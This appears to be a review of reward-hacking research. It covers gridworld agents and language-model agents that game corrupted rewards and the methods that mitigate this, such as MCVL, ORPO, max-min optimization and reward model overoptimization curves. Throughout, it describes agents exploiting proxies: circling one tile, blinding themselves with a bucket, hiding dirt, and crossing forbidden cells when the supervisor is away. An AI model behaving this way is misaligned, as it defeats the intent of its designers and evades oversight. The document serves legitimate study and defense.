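| Absent supervisor | Reaching the goal, with a penalty of 30 for crossing a marked tile while the supervisor is present | The same, but the penalty always applies |
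| Side effects | Reaching the goal | The same, with a penalty of 5 or 10 for pushing a box against a wall or into a corner |

Leike and colleagues trained two deep reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, on the visible reward. They ran each algorithm for a million steps with each of 20 random seeds, then dropped the worst-performing quarter of the runs to reduce variance. In all four environments, both algorithms got a high visible reward and a poor hidden score. For example, the agents moved back and forth on one arrow tile instead of completing laps, and put on the bucket instead of watering the tomatoes.

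All of these runs used a corrupted reward. The plots mark the highest possible hidden score with a dashed line, but no agent trained on that score, so an agent's distance from the line reflects both the flaw in the reward and the weakness of the learner. That weakness was considerable, since even maximizing the visible reward took a lot of tuning. In an environment where the visible reward was correct, both algorithms averaged below −70 on a test board where the lava had shifted by one cell.

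Leike and colleagues warn that an agent trained using the hidden score would not count as progress, because the aim is to find methods that work on new problems. This is a reason not to present a true-reward run as a defense, but the run can still measure what the learner could have achieved.

### Language models on the same boards

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the 2017 environments into text. A language model receives the board as characters and replies with a move. The prompt lists the four possible moves and identifies the character that represents the model, but includes no goal or reward rule.

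The researchers first tested large models without further training. In the boat race, GPT-5-mini ended up stepping on and off one arrow tile and averaged a hidden score of 12.7. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a model that reasons at length before it answers, completed laps and averaged 48.4. Qwen3-235B-Instruct, the version without the long reasoning, averaged −9.1. An explicit instruction to complete laps raised its average to 22.0, so an unclear task accounted for part of the failure.

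A good hidden score could also be accidental. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well in the off-switch environment, where the agent must accept that a certain tile may shut it down. But its written reasoning showed that it walked into the tile because it mistook the tile for an object to collect.

Çağatan and Zhao trained four smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, using GRPO. This method samples several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The scores came only from the observed reward. The table shows the two larger models before and after training. The post-training figures are approximate, and both runs of the 14-billion-parameter model stopped before converging.

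| Environment | Model | Observed / hidden before | Observed / hidden after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent supervisor | 7 billion | −50 / −56 | 25 / 10, in two of three seeds |
| Absent supervisor | 14 billion | −62.5 / −62.5 | 40 / 25 |
| Boat race | 7 billion | −24 / −23 | 22 / 0 |
| Boat race | 14 billion | −35 / −29 | 22 / 0 |

The untrained models scored about equally badly on both measures, so the gap between observed and hidden reward arose in training. The hidden score rose above its untrained level in every row of the table, although Çağatan and Zhao conclude that optimizing the observed reward fails to improve it. The models learned to move around the board competently, which raised both scores, but they stopped well short of the intended behavior.

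The researchers attribute this to poor exploration: a competent model finds a rewarding strategy at once and never tries the safe one. They tested several remedies:

- A variant of the training method, GiGPO, gives credit to individual moves by comparing actions taken from the same position. The models converged on the same behavior.
- A prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the shortcut in the absent supervisor task but did not prevent it.
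- Showing the model its last ten steps instead of two made no difference.
- A small bonus for varied output (a coefficient of 0.01) changed nothing where the models had been failing, and a bonus ten times as large made the output incoherent.

A simpler explanation, consistent with the rewards, is that the 14-billion-parameter model seems to have learned to cross the marked tile when the supervisor is away. In the absent supervisor task, crossing is then the best choice under the observed reward, so even a model that explored perfectly would do it. An agent that always crosses the tile loses 30 in half the episodes, so it averages less than 50 − 15 = 35. An observed reward of 40 is possible only if the model often took the long way when the supervisor was present.

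In the boat race, moving back and forth earns 3 points every second step and loses 1 point every step, for a net 25 points over a 50-step episode. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and earned an observed reward of 24. The observed reward therefore gives a model almost no reason to prefer laps, even if it discovers them.

A run trained on the true reward would help decide between the two explanations. If the same model learned to complete laps when trained on the hidden score, poor exploration could not be the whole problem. The study has no such run, but it includes two environments where the observed reward is correct. Training succeeded in one of them. In the other, where the agent must cross an island without touching water, the models with up to 7 billion parameters learned to walk into the water, which ended the episode early and avoided the penalty for further steps. One seed of the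 14-billion-parameter model nearly reached the maximum. These learners can therefore get stuck even when the reward is correct, and the boat race results alone don't show how much of the failure there happened for the same reason.

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) added a recovery run. The language model's parameters stay fixed, but after every three attempts the model reviews what happened and rewrites a set of rules for itself. In the corrupted-reward run it receives only the observed reward, and in the recovery run it also receives a warning, computed from the hidden score, for each dangerous step.

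In the side effects environment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached an observed reward of 45 and a hidden score of 35 without warnings. With warnings, it reached 43 on both, which is the score of the safe route. Gemini 3 Flash had the same results. The two runs differ only in the warnings, so the improvement comes from that extra data. The method also tolerated many false warnings. When half of all harmless steps triggered a warning, the average hidden score across five environments fell by 15 percent, though it fell by 59 percent in the absent supervisor task.

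Gallego also reports that reviewing the reward alone encourages reward hacking, and gives the boat race as an example. Under a fixed prompt, Claude earned an observed reward of 10 and a hidden score of 20. After three rounds of review without warnings, the median observed reward over three seeds was −5 and the median hidden score was −10. Because the observed reward fell too, the result fits Claude drawing the wrong lesson from a few attempts better than it fits Claude exploiting a flaw.

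### Two learners crossed with two rewards

In 2019, Mancuso and colleagues added a fourth run to the usual three. They trained an ordinary learner and one that used their method for detecting spiky corruption, each separately on the corrupted reward and the true reward. Both learners used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

The experiment uses two five-by-five boards. The agent starts in the bottom right corner, where the true reward is low, and the goal is in the top left. The true reward rises from 6 along the far edges to 10 at the goal. On the first board, Corners, the other two corners show a reward of 11 but have a true reward of 6. The second board, OnTheWay, has two more corrupt cells on the best routes to the goal.

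The scores for Corners are consistent with episodes of eight moves. An agent that always moves up passes three cells worth 6 and reaches the corrupt corner on its fourth move. It collects 11 on that move and on each of the remaining four, when it pushes against the wall. Its observed reward is 3 × 6 + 5 × 11 = 73, and its true reward is 8 × 6 = 48. The best route to the goal earns 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9 and 10, which add up to 64.

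In the table below, training time is the number of episodes until a moving average of the agent's return reached its best value. The last column is this number divided by the ordinary learner's training time on the true reward.

| Board | Learner | Reward used in training | Observed reward | True reward | Episodes | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | Ordinary | Corrupted | 73 | 48 | 5,421 | 0.17 |
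| Corners | Ordinary | True | 64 | 64 | 31,410 | 1.00 |
| Corners | With detection | True | 64 | 64 | 32,250 | 1.03 |
| Corners | With detection | Corrupted | 64 | 64 | 57,000 | 1.81 |
| OnTheWay | Ordinary | Corrupted | 73 | 48 | 4,194 | 0.09 |
| OnTheWay | Ordinary | True | 64 | 64 | 45,310 | 1.00 |
| OnTheWay | With detection | True | 64 | 64 | 51,750 | 1.14 |
| OnTheWay | With detection | Corrupted | 64 | 64 | 94,380 | 2.08 |

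On both boards, the corruption cost the ordinary learner 64 − 48 = 16 points of true reward, a quarter of what it could have earned. The detection method won back all of it:

recovery fraction = (64 − 48) / (64 − 48) = 1

Compared with ordinary learning from the true reward, learning from the corrupted reward with detection needed 1.81 times as many episodes on Corners and 2.08 times as many on OnTheWay.

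### Where the extra training time went

The usual three runs can't explain this delay. The true-reward run and the recovery run differ in both the learner and the reward, so either could be responsible. The fourth run, with the detection method on the true reward, changes one at a time. Mancuso and colleagues included it only as a sanity check, but it allows the delay to be split into two factors:

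| Board | Total delay | Overhead of the method | Cost of the corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | 57,000 / 31,410 ≈ 1.81 | 32,250 / 31,410 ≈ 1.03 | 57,000 / 32,250 ≈ 1.77 |
| OnTheWay | 94,380 / 45,310 ≈ 2.08 | 51,750 / 45,310 ≈ 1.14 | 94,380 / 51,750 ≈ 1.82 |

The total slowdown is the product of the two factors. The overhead factor compares two learners that both train on the true reward. The corruption factor compares training on the true and corrupted rewards for a learner that uses detection. On Corners, the method needed 25,590 more episodes than the true-reward run, of which 840 were overhead. On OnTheWay, it needed 49,070 more, of which 6,440 were overhead.

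If the method had also needed 57,000 episodes on the true reward of Corners, the other three runs would look the same, but the whole delay would be overhead from the method and would occur even on tasks without corruption. The fourth run also tests for false alarms, because a method that mistook clean cells for corrupt ones could lose true reward on a clean board. The method lost no true reward in this run.

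The three runs used in the split all learned to reach the goal, so their training times are comparable. On Corners, the ratio of the two learners' training times on the corrupted reward is 57,000 / 5,421, or about 10.5, but this doesn't measure how much the method slows learning. The ordinary learner needed so few episodes because it learned to reach a corrupt corner, which only takes repeating one move, while the best route to the goal requires several turns.

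The same problem affects the comparison between the corrupted-reward run and the true-reward run. The ordinary learner mastered the corrupted reward in 17% of the time it needed for the true reward on Corners, and in 9% of the time on OnTheWay. The two runs therefore differ in difficulty as well as in whether the reward is correct. Putting the false reward at the end of an equally winding route would remove most of the difference in difficulty.

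It isn't clear why corruption slowed the detection method. Mancuso and colleagues doubt that learning replacement rewards for corrupt cells took the extra time, since these are almost always as good as they can be as soon as the agent has identified the corruption. They suggest that good and bad policies differed less in reward, which makes the better one harder to identify. This explanation doesn't fit Corners well. The clean cells next to each corrupt corner imply a replacement reward of 6, which is the corner's true reward, so once the agent knows those cells, it trains on the true reward everywhere.

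### How much the two boards can support

Some of the difference may be noise. Mancuso and colleagues caution that their episode counts are noisy, and they give a single count for each run without reporting the spread over seeds. An overhead of 3 percent could well be zero. The 14 percent on OnTheWay is also uncertain, but the factors of 1.77 and 1.82 are larger and similar on both boards.

The OnTheWay scores are also puzzling. According to the researchers, the best policy there has to cross a corrupt cell. Such a cell shows more than its true reward, so a run that crosses it should have a higher observed reward than true reward, but the published scores are 64 for both. This weakens the evidence that the method still works when the best route is partly corrupt, which is what the second board was built to test.

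The researchers also had to supply the method with a measure of distance, and they used the number of moves between cells. On Corners, the true reward changes by at most 1 per move, so the assumption of a smooth reward held by construction. If all rewards were doubled, some clean neighbors would differ by 2, and the assumption would fail unless the designers also doubled the distances. In a task with images or text, they would first need to find a distance that tracks a true reward they can't write down. The experiment shows that the method works on 25 cells when its main assumption holds, but not how often the assumption holds elsewhere.

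### A penalty that contains the true reward

Later gridworld studies have not always included the extra runs. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a 25-cell board with four pieces of dirt and a bin. The observed reward counts cells that look clean, and the true reward counts pieces delivered to the bin. An agent can make a cell look clean by covering the dirt with a rug, or by picking it up and never delivering it.

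An agent trained on the observed reward ended with 23 clean-looking cells and no deliveries. The recovery run had an extra penalty for covering dirt and for still carrying a piece at the end of an episode. It also ended with 23 clean-looking cells, but with two of four possible deliveries.

The two deliveries in the recovery run can't be credited to the penalty alone. The run also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning. The demonstrations helped because covering dirt takes one action, while a delivery takes a long sequence that random exploration rarely completes. In an earlier version, newer experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations in memory, and the agent's results fell back toward those of the undefended agent.

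The penalty also gives away more than it seems to. Osei proves that, over any episode,

increase in clean-looking cells = deliveries + penalized events

Each piece of dirt that disappears from view has been delivered, covered or left in the agent's hands, and the last two are the penalized events. The recovery run subtracted two points for each of these events. Leaving aside an extra term that guides the agent toward dirt and the bin, its total reward for an episode was

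deliveries + penalized events − 2 × penalized events = deliveries − penalized events

This is the true reward with a further penalty for cheating. The agent never received the true reward as a separate signal, but the true reward could be calculated exactly from the two signals the agent did receive. The experiment shows that an agent can improve once the designers have identified every way to cheat and assigned a penalty to each. It doesn't test whether a method can recover the true reward when some exploits are unknown.

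Osei used two hand-written policies as reference points. The honest one averaged 3.6 deliveries over 20 random boards, which shows that the task is feasible but not how well the same learner would do on the true reward. Training the learner on the true reward for 800 episodes with the same demonstrations would show whether slow learning or the penalty caused the two missing deliveries.

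## Further control runs in deep reinforcement learning

A recovery run can match the true-reward run because its method works, because it had extra data, or because pretraining had already solved most of the task. Comparing the usual three runs doesn't separate these explanations. Opryshko and colleagues added several control runs to test their screening method, Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL). The results change how much of the success can be credited to MCVL.

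### How the agent screens new experience

MCVL wraps an ordinary learner that keeps its experience in a replay buffer, a memory from which it draws random samples for training. Each item in the buffer is a transition, which consists of a state, an action, the observed reward and the next state. Once a transition with a false reward is in the buffer, the learner can train on it many times, so the agent screens transitions before storing them.

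It uses two networks for this. A reward model, fitted to the observed rewards in the buffer, predicts the reward for any state and action. A value network estimates the total reward still to come. Together they give an estimated return for n steps of behavior:

estimated return = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ

Here each r is a predicted reward, Q is the value network's estimate for everything after step n, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The screening has four steps:

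1. The agent compares the observed reward with the reward model's prediction. If they are close, it stores the transition without further checks.
2. Otherwise, it makes two copies of its networks and trains both for the same number of updates. One copy trains on the existing buffer alone, and the other also gets the new transition in every batch.
3. It runs the two resulting policies from the same starting states and computes their estimated returns, using its current reward model and value network for both.
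4. It stores the transition if the policy trained with it scores at least as high as the other. If not, it discards the transition and restarts the episode.

The agent judges a possible change in its behavior by what it values now. If it has learned that moving a box upward is good, and a new bonus would lead it to push the box down, its current networks give that future a low score. This works only if the forecast runs far enough ahead. Comparing policies before and after a single update did not reliably prevent reward hacking, because the policy changes only when the value network already favors the new behavior.

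Step 2 is a small matched comparison. In an early version, the agent trained only one copy, with the new transition, and compared it with the current policy. The copy sometimes performed better simply because it had trained longer.

Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the estimated return is never off by more than ε, the agent rejects every transition that would lower the true return by more than 2ε and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε. With the settings used in most of their gridworlds, ε is at most about 15.7 times the largest error of the reward model plus 0.21 times the largest error of the value network, with both errors relative to the true reward. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the reward model is roughly right even where the observed reward is false, which is the kind of assumption the No Free Lunch theorem makes necessary.

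### Seven tasks with shared pretraining

The experiments cover four gridworlds, two of them from the 2017 suite, and three tasks in which a simulated robot moves its joints continuously.

| Task | Intended behavior | Source of false reward |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Push a box up a corridor | A cell at the bottom pays 5 points, and triggering it repeatedly moves the box down |
| Absent Supervisor | Reach the goal without crossing a marked cell | Crossing costs nothing in the half of episodes without a supervisor |
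| Tomato Watering | Keep tomatoes watered | A bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Deliver diamonds, not rocks | A switch changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to 10 |
| Reacher | Move an arm's tip to a target | Holding the tip in a small region for 15 steps pays 50 points once |
| Ant | Walk forward | Hitting the ground hard at speed pays a bonus |
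| HalfCheetah | Run forward | Running fast with the front tip close to the ground pays a bonus |

MCVL starts with seed data, which is experience free of reward hacking. For the gridworlds, the researchers collected this data in a safe variant without the source of false reward. For the robots, they used random movements, which rarely trigger the bonuses.

The ordinary learner was a standard algorithm, DDQN in the gridworlds and TD3 for the robots, and the recovery run added MCVL to it. The ordinary learner hacked the reward, while MCVL's final true performance was comparable to the true-reward run's in all seven tasks. On HalfCheetah, MCVL's average was slightly lower, but within the margin of error.

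### A frozen policy and a harmless bonus

The table lists the main controls. The run without pretraining and the harmless bonus were tested only in Box Moving.

| Control | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | No learning after pretraining | Much lower true performance than MCVL on the robot tasks |
| No-Hack variant | The 5-point bonus no longer conflicts with the objective | MCVL rejects nothing and learns the best policy |
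| Frozen reward model | Predicted rewards replace observed ones, and there is no screening | Matches the true-reward run in five of seven tasks |
| No pretraining | No seed data | MCVL does no better than the undefended learner |

Comparison with the frozen policy shows whether the agent needed to learn more after pretraining. If pretraining had already solved the task, an agent that learned nothing new would look like a successful defense. The robot results rule this out, but the frozen policy was a weak baseline there because it was trained on data from random movements.

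The No-Hack variant tests whether the method refuses harmless reward. It moves the bonus cell to the top of the corridor, where collecting it doesn't stop the agent from pushing the box up. Opryshko and colleagues call this variant "the crucial control" on their project page. An agent that avoided every unfamiliar reward would also avoid hacking, but it would miss legitimate improvements. When the researchers tried discarding every transition with an unexpected reward in the original Box Moving task, the agent failed to reach the best performance. MCVL's success with the harmless bonus suggests that it responds to the predicted consequences of a reward and not just to surprise, although one small gridworld is limited evidence.

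### A frozen reward model without screening

MCVL combines a reward model fitted to clean data with a gate that admits or rejects transitions. Opryshko and colleagues removed the gate and kept the reward model to find out which part is responsible for MCVL's results. They had to freeze the reward model after pretraining because, without the gate, it would have learned the false rewards too. The policy and value network continued to learn from its predictions.

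This simpler learner matched the true-reward run in Box Moving, Rocks and Diamonds, Reacher, Ant and HalfCheetah. In these five tasks, clean data and a fixed reward model were enough, so MCVL's lead over the undefended learner can't be attributed to the forecasts. The forecasts also slowed training on the robot tasks, where MCVL took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long to train as the undefended learner.

The gate may have made training more dependable. Without it, three of ten HalfCheetah seeds ended below the worst true-reward seed, compared with one for MCVL. In Ant, the counts were three without the gate and two for MCVL. These differences are too small to establish much with ten seeds. In one Ant seed, the learner without the gate exploited errors in the fixed reward model, so its predicted return rose far above any achievable return while its true performance collapsed.

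The gate's clearest benefit was in Absent Supervisor. Without it, nine of ten seeds fell below the worst true-reward seed, while MCVL stayed level with the true-reward run. The ungated learner's observed return was also low, so it was probably following errors in the reward model rather than collecting false reward from the environment. MCVL's reward model can correct such errors because it keeps learning from admitted transitions. The control removes both the gate and this continued learning, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

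In Tomato Watering, the learner without the gate also did badly, but Opryshko and colleagues point out that the comparison is unfair because their gate had extra information about the tomatoes. Only one of the seven tasks therefore gives clear evidence that MCVL adds something to a fixed reward model. A fixed model should do worst when a new, legitimate source of reward appears after pretraining, as in the No-Hack variant, but the researchers tested the fixed model only on the seven main tasks.

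### What information the recovery run had

Every run started with the same seed data. The undefended learner treats this data as ordinary experience, which a larger false reward can outweigh, while MCVL also uses it to decide which later experience to accept. In Box Moving, some runs avoided hacking after 100 training steps in the safe variant, and all did after 300, even though most had not yet learned the best policy.

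Seed data can also nearly reveal the true reward. In the safe variant of Absent Supervisor, the supervisor is always present, so the penalty always applies, as it does in the true reward. The agent only has to keep acting as if the penalty applies when the supervisor is away.

In Tomato Watering, the researchers also supplied an undeluded transition model, which tracks the real state of the tomatoes even when the agent has the bucket over its head. Without this model, MCVL failed to prevent hacking. The reward model had learned to count watered tomatoes in a setting where appearance and reality agreed, so applying it to the real state gives roughly the true reward. This result shows that the agent can avoid the bucket when its screening has nearly direct access to the true reward, but not that it can discover the deception from corrupted observations.

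In all the main experiments, MCVL also used the environment's true dynamics to score its forecast policies, an advantage the undefended learner did not have. This mattered less, at least in Box Moving, where MCVL did just as well with a transition model learned from 50 episodes of random exploration.

MCVL became less reliable when the full task looked different from the safe variant. Increasing the number of supervisors in Absent Supervisor from one to ten changed only how the board looked, but the reward model's predictions became much worse and the agent detected hacking less consistently. The method also would not fix the boat race if the reward model had already learned that hitting targets is good, because the agent would then accept experience that leads it to circle in the lagoon.

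### Staying close to a trusted policy

Regularization, the main alternative, adds a penalty for moving too far from a trusted policy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume that designers choose an observed reward because it works for familiar behavior. In a traffic simulation, average speed measures traffic flow reasonably well when people drive normally. An agent that maximizes average speed makes its cars block the on-ramps, which speeds up the highway but strands everyone on the ramps. Normal driving almost never leads to this situation, so the correlation between speed and flow under normal driving is little evidence of how the two relate when it does occur.

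The ORPO method starts from a base policy, such as a model of normal driving, and penalizes the agent for visiting states and taking actions in different proportions from that policy. It measures the difference with the χ² divergence, which is zero when the proportions are the same and rises steeply when the agent often does something that is rare under the base policy. A common penalty in language-model training instead compares the probabilities of individual actions, which can miss gradual changes. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, for example, giving slightly less insulin each time is a small change in action but eventually leads to dangerous glucose levels.

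Let r be the correlation between observed and true reward under the base policy. Let d be the agent's gain in observed reward over the base policy and g its gain in true reward, each measured in standard deviations under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

g ≥ (d − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

Suppose that r is 0.8 and the observed reward rises by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1.25, the true reward must rise by at least 0.41 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. The bound applies only if the agent never does anything that has zero probability under the base policy.

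This approach has practical advantages over MCVL. It needs no separate set of hack-free data if designers already have a reasonable policy, and it works in fairly large simulations. The table shows the median true reward over five seeds in each of four tasks, and the recovery fractions calculated from these medians. The traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Task | No penalty | Base policy | ORPO | True-reward run | Fraction for base policy | Fraction for ORPO |
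|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −57.38 | −2.28 | −1.15 | −0.93 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Pandemic | −29.57 | −12.26 | −11.17 | −2.65 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Glucose | −599.0 | −72.6 | −47.6 | −43.4 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Tomato | 2.35 | 5.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 | 0.57 | 1.10 |

In the traffic task, the base policy has a recovery fraction of 0.98 without any training on the reward, because the undefended learner did so badly that almost any policy looks like a near-complete recovery. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between the base policy and the true-reward run ORPO closed, which was 84 percent for traffic, 11 percent for the pandemic, 86 percent for glucose and 124 percent for the tomatoes. On the pandemic task, ORPO avoided disaster but achieved little of the possible improvement over the base policy. These scores are somewhat optimistic because the researchers report results for the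 penalty strength that earned the most true reward on each task.

### When the true-reward run is not the ceiling

Laidlaw and colleagues included the true-reward run as an upper bound, but on the tomato task ORPO scored higher, at 9.17 compared with 8.54. The standard deviations were only about 0.1, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The penalty may have helped by keeping the agent near a competent policy while it learned. Training on the true reward with the same penalty would test this. The 2019 gridworld experiment used the same kind of fourth run to separate the effects of the method and the reward.

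MCVL learned faster than the true-reward run in three gridworlds, but the final results were similar. The recovery fraction could therefore be well above 1 midway through training but would be close to 1 at the end. Running MCVL on the true reward would show whether its screening speeds up learning even without corruption.

A true-reward run can also fail because its reward is only a stand-in for the true one. Laidlaw and colleagues omitted this run from their language-model experiment, where they used a large reward model as the true reward. They found that a policy trained on that model for long enough could hack it too.

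### Whether any penalty strength would work

Opryshko and colleagues argue that regularization faces a dilemma when the best policy is far from the trusted one. A penalty strong enough to prevent hacking may also prevent the improvement that designers want. They tested this in their four gridworlds by comparing three policies for each seed: the frozen policy, a hacking policy trained on the observed reward, and a policy trained on the true reward. Each gets a score of

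observed return − λ × distance from the frozen policy

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The question is whether any positive λ ranks the true-reward policy above both others.

For example, suppose the frozen policy has an observed return of 40. The true-reward policy has a return of 60 and a distance of 2, and the hacking policy has a return of 150 and a distance of 5. The true-reward policy beats the frozen one only if λ is below 10, but beats the hacking one only if λ is above 30, so no λ ranks it above both. If the hacking policy's distance were 20, any λ between 5 and 10 would work.

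The next table gives the percentage of ten seeds for which a suitable λ existed. The test needs policies with some randomness, so the researchers used softmax policies and ε-greedy policies (which act at random 5 percent of the time and otherwise take the action that looks best). They measured distance with the square root of χ² and with the KL divergence, which penalizes rare behavior less steeply.

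| Policy and distance | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| ε-greedy, √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| ε-greedy, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In Rocks and Diamonds, no λ worked, which is strong evidence against this form of regularization with this frozen policy. The other results depend heavily on how the researchers added randomness. Replacing softmax with ε-greedy raises the success rate from 0 to 60 percent in Box Moving and lowers it from 100 to 40 percent in Absent Supervisor. Even a 60 percent success rate overstates how well the method works, since each seed may need a different λ.

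The test ranks three fixed policies without training an agent with the penalty. Regularized training could find a fourth policy that scores higher than all three and also does well on the true reward. The choice of trusted policy also matters. ORPO did very well on Laidlaw and colleagues' version of the tomato task, which used a different base policy.

### Training against the worst plausible reward

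Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, keep the correlation assumption but make fuller use of it. Many different true rewards could have a correlation of r with the observed reward. Their max-min method finds the one that would be worst for the agent's current policy, trains the agent to do better on it, and repeats the process. In the notation used above, this guarantees

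g ≥ rd − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − d²)

In the earlier example with a χ² of 1.25, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.41 to 0.50 standard deviations. With a χ² of 4, the bound barely changes, from −0.25 to −0.24.

Liu and colleagues compared max-min with the reference policy (their term for the base policy), ORPO, and a variant called ORPO*. Both ORPO and max-min use a discriminator network to estimate how far the agent has moved from the reference policy. ORPO* trains this network as thoroughly as max-min does, so including it in the comparison separates the benefit of better estimates from the benefit of the new objective. The table shows true reward, with glucose again in thousands.

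| Task | Reference policy | ORPO | ORPO* | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −799 | −750 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.06 | −11.01 |
| Glucose | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 |
| Tomato | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | – | 16.32 |

Max-min beat the reference policy in all five tasks, but ORPO earned more true reward in three of them. An ensemble, which combines several reward models, scored 16.12 on the language-model task. A version of max-min for rewards that are weighted sums of known features raised the pandemic score to −9.90 and the traffic score to −675.

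The main evidence for max-min is its worst-case scores, which measure performance under the least favorable reward that fits the assumed correlation. On traffic, this score was about −270 for max-min and −19,600 for ORPO. On glucose, it was −1.7 for max-min, −27.5 for ORPO and −8.8 for ORPO*, so better training of the discriminator accounts for nearly three quarters of the improvement. Max-min's lead on this measure is unsurprising because it trains directly for the worst case, but the lead is valuable if designers have little idea which of the possible rewards is the true one.

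Designers also have to choose r without knowing the true reward. The researchers tried nine values, from 0.1 to 0.9, on each of four tasks. Max-min earned more true reward than the reference policy in only 13 of the 36 cases, and ORPO, with penalty strengths calculated from the same values, did so in 15. Liu and colleagues generally chose r by the worst-case score, which doesn't require the true reward, whereas the penalty strength in the original ORPO experiments was chosen by true reward.

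The study has no run trained on the true reward, so it doesn't show how much improvement was still possible. The scores from Laidlaw and colleagues aren't a safe substitute, because the two setups evidently differ. Their base policy scored −2,280 on traffic, while the reference policy here scored −1,004.

### A cleaning robot without a true-reward run

Osei's cleaning gridworld also lacks a true-reward run. The undefended agent made no deliveries and the penalized one made two of four, so the recovery fraction is 2 divided by the number of deliveries a true-reward run would make. The fraction is 0.5 if that run would make all four, and 1 if the learner could manage only two even with the true reward. Osei attributes the missing deliveries to inefficient movement near the edges of the board. This inefficiency would probably affect a true-reward run too, but nobody has tested this.

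The penalized agent's 300 extra episodes are a smaller problem. The undefended agent's true reward stayed near zero throughout its 500 episodes, and its random exploration had fallen to the minimum after 300. The observed reward is also no higher for a delivery, so another 300 episodes would probably have changed little. But the penalized agent's true reward rose during training, so some of its advantage may come from the extra episodes. Comparing both agents after 500 episodes would remove this uncertainty.

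The published counts also show that the penalty did not stop every exploit, although Osei describes the final policy as neither covering nor abandoning dirt. The penalized agent had one penalized event and never covered any dirt, so it must have ended the episode still carrying a piece. At least one of the two undelivered pieces was therefore dirt that the agent had picked up and the observed reward had counted as cleaned.

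## Learned reward models and weak labels scored against a known standard

The designers of a gridworld write down its true reward, but for a language model that answers questions, the true reward is what people would think of each answer, which no program can compute. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train such models, starts with people comparing pairs of answers. A reward model, a language model that outputs a score, learns from these comparisons to predict which answer people prefer. Training then adjusts the policy, here the model that writes the answers, to raise that score.

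The reward model's score is the observed reward, and it can be wrong, especially for answers unlike the ones people compared. To measure the harm, researchers would have to ask people to judge new answers from every stage of many training runs. This is too expensive, so they replace human judgment with a known standard in their experiments.

### A gold reward model in place of people

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers, and its score counts as the true reward by definition. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model marked the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred, producing 100,000 comparisons. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these and used the other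 10,000 to measure the proxies' errors. They then optimized a policy against one proxy at a time and scored the results with the gold model.

The experiments optimized against the proxy in two ways. Best-of-n selection generates n answers from an unchanged policy and returns the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy's parameters. The table shows what best-of-n selection returned for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" when the proxy had 12 million parameters.

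| Answers generated | Answer returned | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado, described as a swirling cloud of air | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole, described as a weakness that lets water in | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Of the 100 answers, the one selected had a proxy score that was far too high. Scores for a single question vary erratically like this, but averages over many questions follow a smooth curve. The average gold score first rises and then falls, while the average proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues call this pattern overoptimization.

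### The overoptimization curves

The curves use the KL divergence between the starting policy and the optimized one as a measure of how much optimization has taken place. For best-of-n selection, it depends only on n:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With d as the square root of this divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the average gain in gold score over the starting policy:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

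reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficient α determines the early rise and β the later decline. Both are fitted separately for each method and can vary with the proxy's size and training data. For 1,000 answers, the divergence is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91, so d is 2.43. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the gain is 2.43 × (1 − 0.25 × 2.43) = 0.95.

| Answers generated | d | Gain in gold score |
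|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The peak is at d = α/(2β), which is 2 here. Choosing among 60,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing among ten. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still predicted the results well.

The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Its slope is infinite at zero, so it can't be right at the very start of training. Reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting policy for the same gain, so the divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods.

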